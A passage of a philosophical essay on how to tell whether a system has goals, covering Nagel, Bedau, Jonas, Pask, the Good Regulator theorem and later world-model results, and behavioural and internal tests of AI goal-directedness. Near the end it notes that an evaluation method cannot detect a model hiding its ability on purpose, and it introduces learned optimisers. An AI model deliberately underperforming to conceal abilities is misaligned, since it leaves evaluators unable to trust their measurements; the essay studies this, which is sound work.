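Nagel tried to make that distinction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Suppes recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012) that Nagel considered the approach of Sommerhoff and Wiener the most reasonable one available. Nagel described a system by variables that belong to its parts. The system is goal-directed if a change in one variable would by itself take it out of its goal state, but changes in the others compensate.

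Bedau illustrates this with a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When drinking adds an extra 3 millilitres of water a minute to the blood, the level stays the same if the kidneys remove 2 millilitres a minute more than before and the muscles release 1 less. Nagel called such a system persistent, because it adjusts to events that threaten its goal, and plastic, because it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points.

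A pendulum is also persistent and plastic in these senses, so Nagel added that the controlling variables must be independent of one another. Any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at that moment. For a pendulum, the pull along the arc is

F = mg sin θ

where m is the mass of the bob, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and θ is the angle from the vertical. For a one-kilogram bob, the pull is 1.7 newtons at 10 degrees and 4.9 newtons at 30 degrees. The laws of mechanics permit no other pull at those angles, so the displacement and the pull are not independent and the pendulum fails. But the laws of physics do permit a room at 18 degrees with the furnace either on or off. The furnace comes on because someone has wired it to a thermostat.

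Nagel's requirement makes explicit what Sommerhoff's treatment of mismatched pairs left uncertain. It also means that an observer needs evidence beyond the system's behaviour. In a working thermostat, temperature and heating always go together in the same way, so a record of its behaviour looks like the record of a law of nature. To find out that the connection comes from the wiring, the observer needs to know the parts and the laws that govern them. Nagel's account is therefore partly structural, although he wanted a behavioural one.

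The requirement also makes the classification depend on what scientists know at the time. If they discovered a law connecting two supposedly independent variables, they would have to stop calling the system goal-directed. In a passage quoted by Suppes, Nagel gave the example of falling bodies and rising smoke, which people once thought were seeking their natural places. He wrote that it was an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems had an objective basis. According to Suppes, Nagel later accepted this dependence on known laws as an honest admission about the state of science. But it seems odd that a discovery in physiology could change whether a rat has goals. A defender could answer that the real laws determine whether the rat has goals, and that scientists may be wrong about whether it does.

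The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed a more plainly structural account in 1974. He called behaviour teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program" (quoted in Nahas). His main example was the genetic program, but he also counted the weight inside a loaded die as a program. He put movements that simply follow from physical laws, such as a pendulum's, in a separate class. But a pendulum's bob is also a weight that gravity draws to a particular place, so the distinction seems to depend on someone having put the weight in the die for a reason.

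Nagel objected that a program is not sufficient for goal-directedness. His counterexample, which Suppes reports, was the knee-jerk reflex, which is controlled by a program in Mayr's sense but lacks persistence. If someone blocks the leg, the reflex does not complete the kick another way. Mayr's definition also explains only where goal-directedness comes from, so we must already be able to recognise goal-directedness to apply it.

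### Pendulums with more parts

Bedau argues that Nagel's requirement fails however one interprets it. If it means only that two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets it, because its swing depends on gravity and on the length of the band, which changes with temperature. If it means that two independent forces must restore the system, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies, because both gravity and the magnet pull the bob back. Also requiring the two forces to act in coordination would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would exclude the system that regulates water in the blood too, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other.

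Requiring the forces that disturb the system to be independent of those that restore it would exclude all these pendulums. It would also exclude the animals and machines that the definition is supposed to include, because their corrections depend on the disturbances when they work properly.

Nagel revised his requirement in 1977, in reply to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. He now required disturbance and correction to be independent except for the connection that the system itself creates. His example was Watt's governor. If someone disconnects it from the engine, its arms can spread to any angle at any engine speed. No law of nature links the angle to the speed, so the link must come from how the machine is built.

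Bedau replies that the marble in the bowl passes this test too. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing balances a push on the marble, so the balance also depended on how the system was put together. But the two cases are less alike than he suggests, because a disconnected governor still has arms that can spread, whereas a shattered bowl no longer exerts any force towards its bottom. Nagel's requirement is easier to defend if it means that someone could disconnect the correction from the disturbance while leaving both in existence. A servo meets this requirement because someone can cut the wire from its sensor and leave the motor running, but a pendulum does not, because cutting its string removes the correction altogether.

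This interpretation also excludes Bedau's most elaborate example, which he used against the suggestion that a complex and indirect causal connection is enough to make a system goal-directed. He imagined two linked pendulums in a gravity-free chamber, with a magnet powered by a distant waterfall and a temperature that depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The magnet still pulls the bob back directly, and none of the machinery senses the bob's displacement and switches on a correction.

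But the improved requirement also admits systems that do not seem goal-directed. Suppose a warm sea produces clouds, which shade the water until it cools. The laws of nature allow any amount of cloud at any sea temperature at a given moment, and a wind can blow the clouds away and leave the sea warm. The correction is therefore separable from the disturbance, but few people would say that the sea has the goal of staying cool. A defender of Nagel could accept the sea as a natural thermostat, or could require that the arrangement exist *because* it produces its result, as a thermostat does. The second option would exclude the sea, but it would make a system's goal depend on its history, which is not part of its present behaviour or structure.

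Bedau himself thinks that value is at least part of what pendulums lack. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to test whether a surface is stable. The marble moves as it would in any bowl, but its movement now benefits someone, so it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Something can benefit only if it has interests of its own. Bedau thinks a plant has such interests but a whirlpool in a draining bath does not, although both need a supply of water to continue.

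If Bedau is right, the behaviour and parts of the marble and bowl do not determine whether they serve a goal, because the behaviour and parts are the same in all three cases. His examples are convincing about functions, but less so about goals. A moth that flies round a lamp until it burns gets no benefit from the flight. Bedau could reply that the moth's way of steering usually benefits it. A torpedo that goes on chasing ships after its navy has surrendered is harder for him to explain, because it may no longer benefit anyone, yet it steers exactly as it did before.

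### Jonas on having a purpose

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas had already connected purpose with the interests of living things. He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it, and Jonas thought that a sensor and a rudder did not give it a purpose of its own.

Jonas argued that perception, movement and desire all help make an animal's behaviour purposive, and that the cyberneticians had described only the first two. A hungry dog that smells food runs to it because it wants to eat, whereas a homing torpedo detects a ship and turns towards it without wanting anything.

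He based this difference on metabolism. A living body survives only by taking in material and renewing itself. A machine still exists when it is switched off, but an animal dies if its metabolism stops for long. An animal therefore has needs, and it matters to the animal whether its actions succeed. On this view neither the torpedo nor the pendulum is goal-directed, and making the torpedo's behaviour more plastic would not change that.

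A physiologist can discover that something has a metabolism by studying its materials and parts, but this does not settle whether survival matters to it. Jonas thought that even simple organisms have some kind of inner life, though none of the three kinds of observation that the earlier definitions rely on would establish this.

The best reply to Jonas is to imagine a machine whose existence depends on its own activity, as an animal's does. Walter's tortoises already returned to a hutch to recharge. Suppose a machine also had parts that constantly wore out, and that it would fall apart for good unless it found materials and rebuilt them. If Jonas accepted that this machine had purposes, his objection would apply to torpedoes but not to machines in general. If he said that it still lacked an inner life, then metabolism would not be what makes the difference, and he would have to explain how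 we know that a bacterium has an inner life and the machine does not.

Metabolism alone is not sufficient either, at least if it means only a continual exchange of material. A candle flame lasts only while it takes in fresh wax and oxygen, but nobody thinks it has a purpose. Jonas could point out that a flame does nothing to find more wax, whereas an animal searches for food and tries something else when the search fails. This is a good answer, but it relies on the flexible behaviour that Sommerhoff and Braithwaite had tried to define. Jonas is right that a torpedo has nothing to lose by missing, which is a good reason to deny that it cares about the ship, but not to deny that it is directed at the ship.

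### Pask on goals for a system and goals in it

The English cybernetician Gordon Pask discussed the meaning of "goal" in *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences* (1969). He distinguished a purpose *for* a system, which someone assigns to it, from a purpose *in* the system. He thought that how far an observer can separate the two depends on whether the system uses language.

Pask used "taciturn" for systems that cannot discuss their goals, such as thermostats and laboratory rats. An observer asserts or discovers a goal in such a system and from then on treats it as the goal for the system. "Language-oriented" systems, such as people, can accept a goal from someone else and describe goals of their own.

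In his tracking experiments, Powers worked out from the cursors' movements which cursor each subject had chosen to hold steady. He could also have asked the subjects, who might have mentioned goals that he could not have inferred from those movements, such as impressing the experimenter or finishing in time for lunch.

Stating a goal is arguably only more behaviour. An engineer could fit a torpedo with a recording that announces its intention to sink a ship, but this would not give the torpedo a new goal. Pask also requires a language-oriented system to be able to adopt goals that people give it. But a thermostat adopts the goal of 20 degrees when someone turns the dial, and a modern one also displays the setting. Pask could answer that a thermostat cannot question the instruction or propose a different temperature. The difference is real, though one of degree, and an observer can detect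 it by giving more instructions and watching how the system responds.

People's statements about their goals can also be wrong, as when someone sincerely claims to be giving up smoking but buys cigarettes every day. An observer should compare such statements with the person's conduct rather than treat them as direct access to an inner goal. Conversation is still useful evidence because it gives the observer new inputs and outputs to study without examining the person's internal structure. Pask's distinction therefore depends on observable outputs and counterfactual behaviour, though explaining what inside the speaker makes a statement true may require other facts.

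Pask's attention to the person who assigns a goal fits with second-order cybernetics, which applies cybernetic ideas to cybernetics itself. A later paper in that tradition, *The purpose of cybernetics*, argues that this approach requires radically rethinking goals and purpose. Bedau gives two good reasons to reject one possible conclusion, that a system has a goal only relative to an observer who takes an interest in it. First, there are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and they pursue their goals without anyone taking an interest. Second, caring very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

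## Whether a successful regulator must contain a model

Sommerhoff's directive correlation described how well an action fits its surroundings, but not what inside the system produces the fit. Twenty years later, Conant and Ashby (1970) built on his scheme in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is the part of a system that acts to keep some outcome within set limits despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby tried to prove that any regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. If they were right, an observer who saw an animal regulate well could infer part of its internal structure without opening it. They concluded that the brain must model its environment.

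### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the system is everything outside the brain, including the bird and the gun. Disturbances such as the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the hunter's posture affect the system. The regulator's response and the state of the system together determine the outcome, which is good if the shot hits the bird.

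For the proof, Conant and Ashby set the good outcomes aside and measured failure by the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the probability is spread more evenly over more outcomes. They preferred entropy to an average error because it also works for outcomes that an investigator can sort but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator would give a lower entropy.

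Suppose a lamp stands on a turntable with three positions, so that it lights wall A, B or C. It starts at A. Someone turns the table clockwise by zero, one or two places, each equally often, and the regulator then turns it clockwise by some number of places.

| Disturbance | Regulator stays still | Regulator turns one place | Regulator turns two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| One place | B | C | A |
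| Two places | C | A | B |

If the regulator never moves, the lamp lights each wall a third of the time and the entropy is about 1.58 bits. If it turns one place after a disturbance of two and otherwise stays still, the lamp lights A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, which gives 0.92 bits. If it also turns two places after a disturbance of one, the lamp always ends at A and the entropy is zero.

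The proof describes a regulator by the probability of each response in each state of the system. Suppose that after a disturbance of one place, a regulator sometimes turns two places, which gives A, and sometimes stays still, which gives B. If it more often chose the response that leads to the outcome already more common overall, the probabilities of A and B would become more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. The original regulator was therefore not optimal, so all the responses an optimal regulator uses in any one state lead to the same outcome.

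An optimal regulator may still vary its responses needlessly. If it could also turn the table three places, it might sometimes do that instead of staying still, and the lamp would end up in the same position. Conant and Ashby called such variation unnecessary complexity. A regulator without it gives exactly one response to each system state, so its response is a function of the state. They wrote this function as a mapping h from the set of system states, S, to the set of responses, R. For a regulator that keeps the lamp on A, h pairs no disturbance with staying still, a disturbance of one place with a turn of two, and a disturbance of two places with a turn of one.

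This mapping is all they proved. They acknowledged that an optimal regulator that varies needlessly is not a model in their sense, which contradicts the "every" in their title.

### What Conant and Ashby called a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objected that a function of the system's state need not be a model in any ordinary sense. People usually make a model to reconstruct something they cannot see from what they can. But if the regulator turned the table anticlockwise, its best rule would be to copy the disturbance, which a mechanical linkage could do. The linkage would count as a model because copying is a function.

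A regulator can also ignore the state completely. Suppose it can release a spring that pulls the lamp back to A from any position. A regulator that releases the spring every time is optimal. It counts as a model too, because a constant response is a function of the state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *General agents contain world models*.

Conant and Ashby compared many things that people call models, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and conceded that almost any claim that a regulator must contain a model could be made true by adjusting the definitions. They nevertheless said in their abstract that the regulator would be isomorphic with the system, which suggests that the two match state by state. The theorem establishes only a mapping, which can merge all the states into one.

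Wentworth also objects that the proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. A hunter doesn't know the exact wind at the bird's height and has to estimate it from moving leaves. A model would be useful for making that kind of estimate, but the proof's assumption makes estimating unnecessary.

The theorem is also somewhat at odds with the 1943 account of purpose by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, which centred on feedback. Conant and Ashby considered regulation that responds to errors primitive, because an error must occur before it can act. For example, a cow makes more heat after its blood cools. But if icy air blows past the cow, its skin detects the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. A regulator that detects the cause of a disturbance can in principle be perfect. Their ideal regulator is therefore more like an actuator that senses each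 push and cancels it than like a servo.

Powers's tracking experiments show that the mapping reveals little about a regulator's internal structure. His subjects' hand movements were very nearly a function of the hidden disturbance, much as the theorem requires, but only because the subjects kept correcting the cursor. Someone who found the mapping might have looked in the brain for a representation of the disturbance, although a feedback loop was enough to explain the mapping.

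Conant and Ashby showed that anyone who knows the system's state can predict the simplest optimal regulator's response. This is a description of the regulator's behaviour. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the theorem correct but trivial, which is about right for the mathematics. Conant and Ashby did not prove that the brain contains something more than this mapping from states to responses, as their claim about the brain requires.

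The theorem also does not identify a goal. Other rules would keep the lamp always on B or always on C. The outcome has zero entropy under each of the three rules, so the regulators are equally successful by this measure, even if only wall A has a painting on it. By the same measure, a greenhouse controller that reliably freezes the plants is as good as one that reliably keeps them warm. Conant and Ashby could have used their set of good outcomes to distinguish these cases, but someone would have had to choose that set.

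### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first assumed that the regulator has only some evidence about the system's state, and replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by probability. The best response then depends only on how probable the evidence makes each state. If dark clouds and a falling barometer each make rain 60 per cent likely, the best decision is the same in both cases. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also covers cases where chance affects the outcome.

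This still shows only that the regulator acts *as if* it had worked out the probabilities. To show that it must contain a model, Wentworth added a memory. The regulator sees some evidence, stores a summary of it, and later receives a second piece of information that determines which decision it faces. It has to make that decision using the summary because it no longer has the original evidence.

Suppose someone studies the sky in the morning and writes a note. In the afternoon they are offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, and they must decide whether to buy it using only the note. If the ticket always costs 50p, the note need only record whether rain is more likely than not. If the price could be anything, the note must record the probability of rain, because a 65p ticket is worth buying at a 70 per cent chance but not at 60 per cent. If the note must also contain nothing unnecessary,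 it will leave out whether the evidence came from clouds or a barometer, and notes and probabilities will correspond one to one.

This is a simple case of Wentworth's result, which assumes that the regulator makes optimal decisions, stores information for later use, stores as little as possible, and faces a sufficiently varied range of decisions. The range is sufficiently varied if, whenever two pieces of evidence give different probabilities, at least one possible decision has a different best answer. Under these conditions, the stored summary must match the probabilities, though the regulator can encode them in any way.

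It is much more reasonable to call a summary of this kind a "model" than to call a spring one. The result also comes closer to establishing what is inside the regulator, but partly because Wentworth makes an assumption about this. Good decisions at every price show that the note distinguishes the different probabilities, but not that it contains nothing else. A real animal may also remember the clouds, and we could not rule this out from its betting record. The claim that the summary matches the probabilities exactly depends on the assumption that storage uses resources and that the regulator wastes none of it.

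The note does not reveal the regulator's goal either. A farmer who hopes for rain and a cricketer who dreads it could use the same note. Because the note has to be usable for any decision that may come up, it contains no information about which decision the regulator will face or what its goal will be.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether an AI agent can pursue many different goals without learning how its environment works. They defined a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They argued that anyone can recover such a model from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent.

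They assumed an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the state fully and has at least two actions. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences, and its policy determines an action from the goal and the history so far. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

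A hypothetical robot pushes a stiff door, which opens on 70 per cent of pushes and then closes again. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open on more than k. The robot cannot change how often the door opens, so its choice of arm is in effect a bet on whether the door will open more than k times.

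A perfect robot raises its right arm when k is 6, because "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, and its left arm when k is 7, because "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62. The experimenter increases k from zero, sees the switch at 7 and divides by ten to get 0.7. The experimenter only needs to see the robot's first action, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

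A less competent robot gives a rougher estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues proved a general limit on the error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, with two sub-goals for each push and one for raising an arm. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.20 for ten pushes and about 0.06 for 100 pushes (depth 201). So even an agent that often fails must reflect the probabilities accurately if its failure rate stays below a fixed limit for very long goals.

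The argument requires an agent that can achieve goals taking more than one step. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover any information about the size of a transition probability from an agent that is optimal only for single-step goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If two buttons are equally likely to light a lamp, pressing either is optimal whether the chance is 1 or 99 per cent.

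They tried a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With depth set to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents had an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it did not test the more interesting case of an agent built without one.

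*General agents contain world models* could be misread as a title about an agent's internal mechanism. A policy describes behaviour, since it relates the goals and histories an agent receives to the actions it takes. A machine could look up every action in an enormous list. If the list gave good actions for every goal, the experimenter could recover the figure of 0.7 from it, although no entry in the list is a probability and no part of the machine predicts anything. Someone who observed only actions could not tell this machine from one that calculates probabilities. Richens and colleagues accept this, since they claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

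The theorem of Richens and colleagues constrains what is inside an agent in a way that Conant and Ashby's does not. Whatever produces the policy must hold enough information to determine the transition probabilities within the error limit. A robot that always raised its left arm would fail badly when k was zero, so the constant function that counted as a model in 1970 does not meet this requirement. The theorem requires information but no particular parts, and it does not establish where the information came from. A designer who knew how the door worked could have built it in, although Richens and colleagues write that the agent must have *learned* it.

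Other researchers have dropped some of these qualifications. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments of AI agents, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. This is true in the sense that Richens and colleagues defined, but it does not mean that such an agent needs a separate component that simulates its surroundings. The term "world model" is easy to misunderstand because its uses, as listed in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), range from models of dynamics to video generators. The restriction to environments the agent can fully observe may matter less now, because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove it.

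The theorem cannot show what an agent's goal is, because the experimenter supplies the goals. Richens and colleagues present their result as one of three related inferences. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and an environment, and their method derives the environment from a policy and a goal.

Someone who captures an unfamiliar machine may know only its policy. Suppose the robot raises its left arm when k is 1, betting that the door will open at most once in ten pushes. It may have badly underestimated how likely the door is to open, or it may be trying to lose. To infer either the robot's belief or its goal from this bet, the captor must assume the other. Richens and colleagues avoid this difficulty by studying agents that accept any purpose given to them. In Pask's terms, these are purposes *for* the agents,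 which leaves open whether there is any purpose *in* them.

### Beliefs assigned by an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. On this account, the model depends on the observer as well as the regulator. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, theirs covers all successful regulators, including unnecessarily complex ones and ones that sense only part of their environment.

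Their definition begins with a "good set", the acceptable combinations of regulator state and environment state. The regulator succeeds if the good set contains a non-empty group of combinations that the system never leaves once inside. They call this group a regulating set.

The thermostat in the earlier example turns its furnace on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the room warms by one degree a minute with the furnace on and cools at the same rate with it off, the system cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. If temperatures from 19 to 21 are good, these four combinations form a regulating set.

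The observer finds the thermostat's "beliefs" by listing the temperatures paired with each of its states in that set. When the thermostat is on, its "belief" is that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 and then heated it for a minute would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then read 21, they would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat switches off at this point, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes the right answer. This belief is less exact than it could be, but Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget. Their proof shows that updating beliefs consistently in this way is equivalent to the condition that the system never leaves the regulating set.

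The beliefs attributed to the thermostat depend on the observer's choices. A second observer who accepts anything from 18 to 22 degrees can choose a larger regulating set. This observer then attributes to the same thermostat the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees when the thermostat is on, and between 19 and 22 when it is off. An observer can also choose an environment other than the real one. If the thermostat would also keep an aquarium between 19 and 21 degrees, an observer may attribute beliefs about an aquarium to it even when it is installed in a living room.

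Some of these beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can interpret it as always believing that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, whatever the door does. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The theorem covers both, so proving that a regulator has a model in this sense reveals almost nothing unless the observer also knows how much its beliefs vary with what happens. To find this out, the observer needs to know the regulator's states and how they change, but not which parts produce them, so Ashby's transition table would often be enough.

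Virgo and colleagues insist that the patterns which make an interpretation possible are real, and the thermostat example supports this. An observer who accepted only exactly 20 degrees would find no regulating set, because the room never stays at that temperature. The thermostat's behaviour therefore rules out some claims about what it successfully regulates. But it is consistent with many others, including the useless claim that every temperature is acceptable, which any machine would satisfy.

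The observer chooses the machine's goal and then uses the theorem to assign the machine beliefs that match it, so citing those beliefs as evidence of the goal would be circular. Virgo and colleagues consider ways to remove the observer's choice, including defining the good set as every state in which the system still exists. This would fit Jonas's view that purpose comes from an organism's need to keep itself alive. But a doorstop would then succeed just by continuing to exist, and a torpedo would fail whenever it hit a ship, because the explosion would destroy it.

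## Testing AI systems for goals by behaviour and by internals

An observer gains little by assigning beliefs to a thermostat, because anyone who knows its two switching temperatures can already predict it. But a chess program's opponent, who cannot follow its millions of calculations, can often guess its next move by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that such predictive success was enough to justify attributing a goal, and some current tests of AI systems apply his idea by measuring behaviour. Other researchers look for goals in a system's internal workings.

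### Dennett's stance and Block's machine

In Dennett's strategy, the intentional stance, an observer works out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have in its situation and predicts that it will act rationally on them. According to his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), anything whose performance one can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". He therefore agreed with Rosenblueth and Wiener that an observer can find out whether a machine has a goal without opening it.

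His test also works when the goal object is missing, as the pin is in Perry's example, because an observer can predict the search by assuming that the person wants the pin and believes it is in the room.

Ned Block took the opposite view of intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), arguing that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one was intelligent.

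Block's example was a machine that looks up its half of a conversation. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build it in practice, because if a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of ten turns, the tenth reply alone would need 10³⁰ entries. But the machine is possible in principle, and most people agree it understands nothing.

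Defenders of the behavioural view had usually answered such cases by proposing another experiment, which does not help here because the programmers have already stored a good answer to every remark. The observer could expose the machine only by talking for longer than its table allows, and Moore's theorems suggest that the observer could not know how long that was without knowing something about the machine's internal structure.

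In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this and its internal processes do not. He compares the machine to a man who courts someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The comparison is apt, since the eloquence belongs to the friend just as the machine's good sense belongs to its programmers. But it gives the behavioural view little support, because a listener who cannot hear the whispering has to find out where the lines come from, which is a fact about how the man produces his behaviour.

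One can adapt Block's argument to goals. Suppose a torpedo's rudder follows a table that lists an angle for every possible sequence of sounds, and the torpedo chases ships as well as any other. Dennett would attribute the same goal to it as to a torpedo with an ordinary steering circuit. People's intuitions are less firm here than they are about conversation, because the ordinary circuit does not understand anything either.

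### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. They define a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps predict what it does.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

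To score this mouse, the investigator needs a prediction of what an imperfect cheese-seeker would do. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a mouse could achieve, and at each level they use the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, this model mouse chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the utility of the move and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is:

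MEG = max over β of E[log p(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here p(d | s) is the probability that the model mouse makes move d when the cheese is at s, n is the number of possible moves, and E is the average over what the real mouse does. The logarithms are natural. If the mouse makes several decisions, the investigator adds their contributions.

The best value of β for this mouse is log 2, which makes the model mouse go to the cheese 80 per cent of the time too. The first term is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives log ½, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that ignores the cheese scores zero.

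A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance isn't accidental either, and they suggest using a minus sign to distinguish the two cases if needed.

They also tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, an agent following the best policy scored lower for that goal, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it appeared strongly directed at those squares alone, a narrower goal than the one the experimenters had given it.

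The formula compares the goal hypothesis only with random guessing, so it does not solve the equilibrium problem. Suppose someone places a marble on the left or right side of a bowl and treats the direction it rolls as its decision and reaching the bottom as its goal. The marble always rolls towards the bottom and gets the full 0.69. Dennett could answer that gravity predicts the marble just as well, so nobody needs to attribute a desire to it, but the formula does not include that comparison. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which MacDermott and colleagues discuss, comes closer by estimating the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

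The score also depends on which outcomes the investigator measures. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing its own actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goals in terms of the text it produces would not be very informative. A low score is also inconclusive, because the system may be pursuing an outcome the investigator did not measure.

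### Willingness and ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might often miss the cheese and score badly, however hard it tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a system's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to reach it. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance for its ability − random performance)

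where each performance is an average over many attempts. Suppose a model stacks two blocks to make a tower as tall as possible. If random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, full use of its abilities would give 17, and it actually achieves 16, then it scores 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's ability to build a tall tower from two blocks by testing each part of the task separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, and averaging four measurements halves that error. One test asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers then simulated a builder that made the same errors as the model but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They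 used the height of its towers as an estimate of the best the model could do with its ability.

They tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with three to five blocks at a time. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. No model made full use of its abilities in every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

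The researchers also tried telling a model to "really go for it" or telling it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its performance and discouragement lowered it, but even an encouraged model fell well short of what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four building tasks. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable feature of a model, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

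The measurement result is convincing as a finding about performance. A model that estimates heights well as a separate task but badly while building has an ability it isn't using. Everitt and colleagues also checked that the longer text of the larger task did not explain the drop. It is less certain that the cause is unwillingness, because developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short. The model would then be weighing the goal of building the tower against the goal of being brief, much as an animal weighs food against effort.

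The method also depends on the model trying hard in the separate tests. A model that took a single careless measurement in every task would seem unable to do better, and could score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, which is plausible for models that lose interest or get distracted. The assumption would fail for a model that had a reason to hide its ability. Since they infer both ability and willingness from behaviour, they have no independent way to detect this concealment.

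### Searching inside and reading activations

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a structural definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They state that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs.

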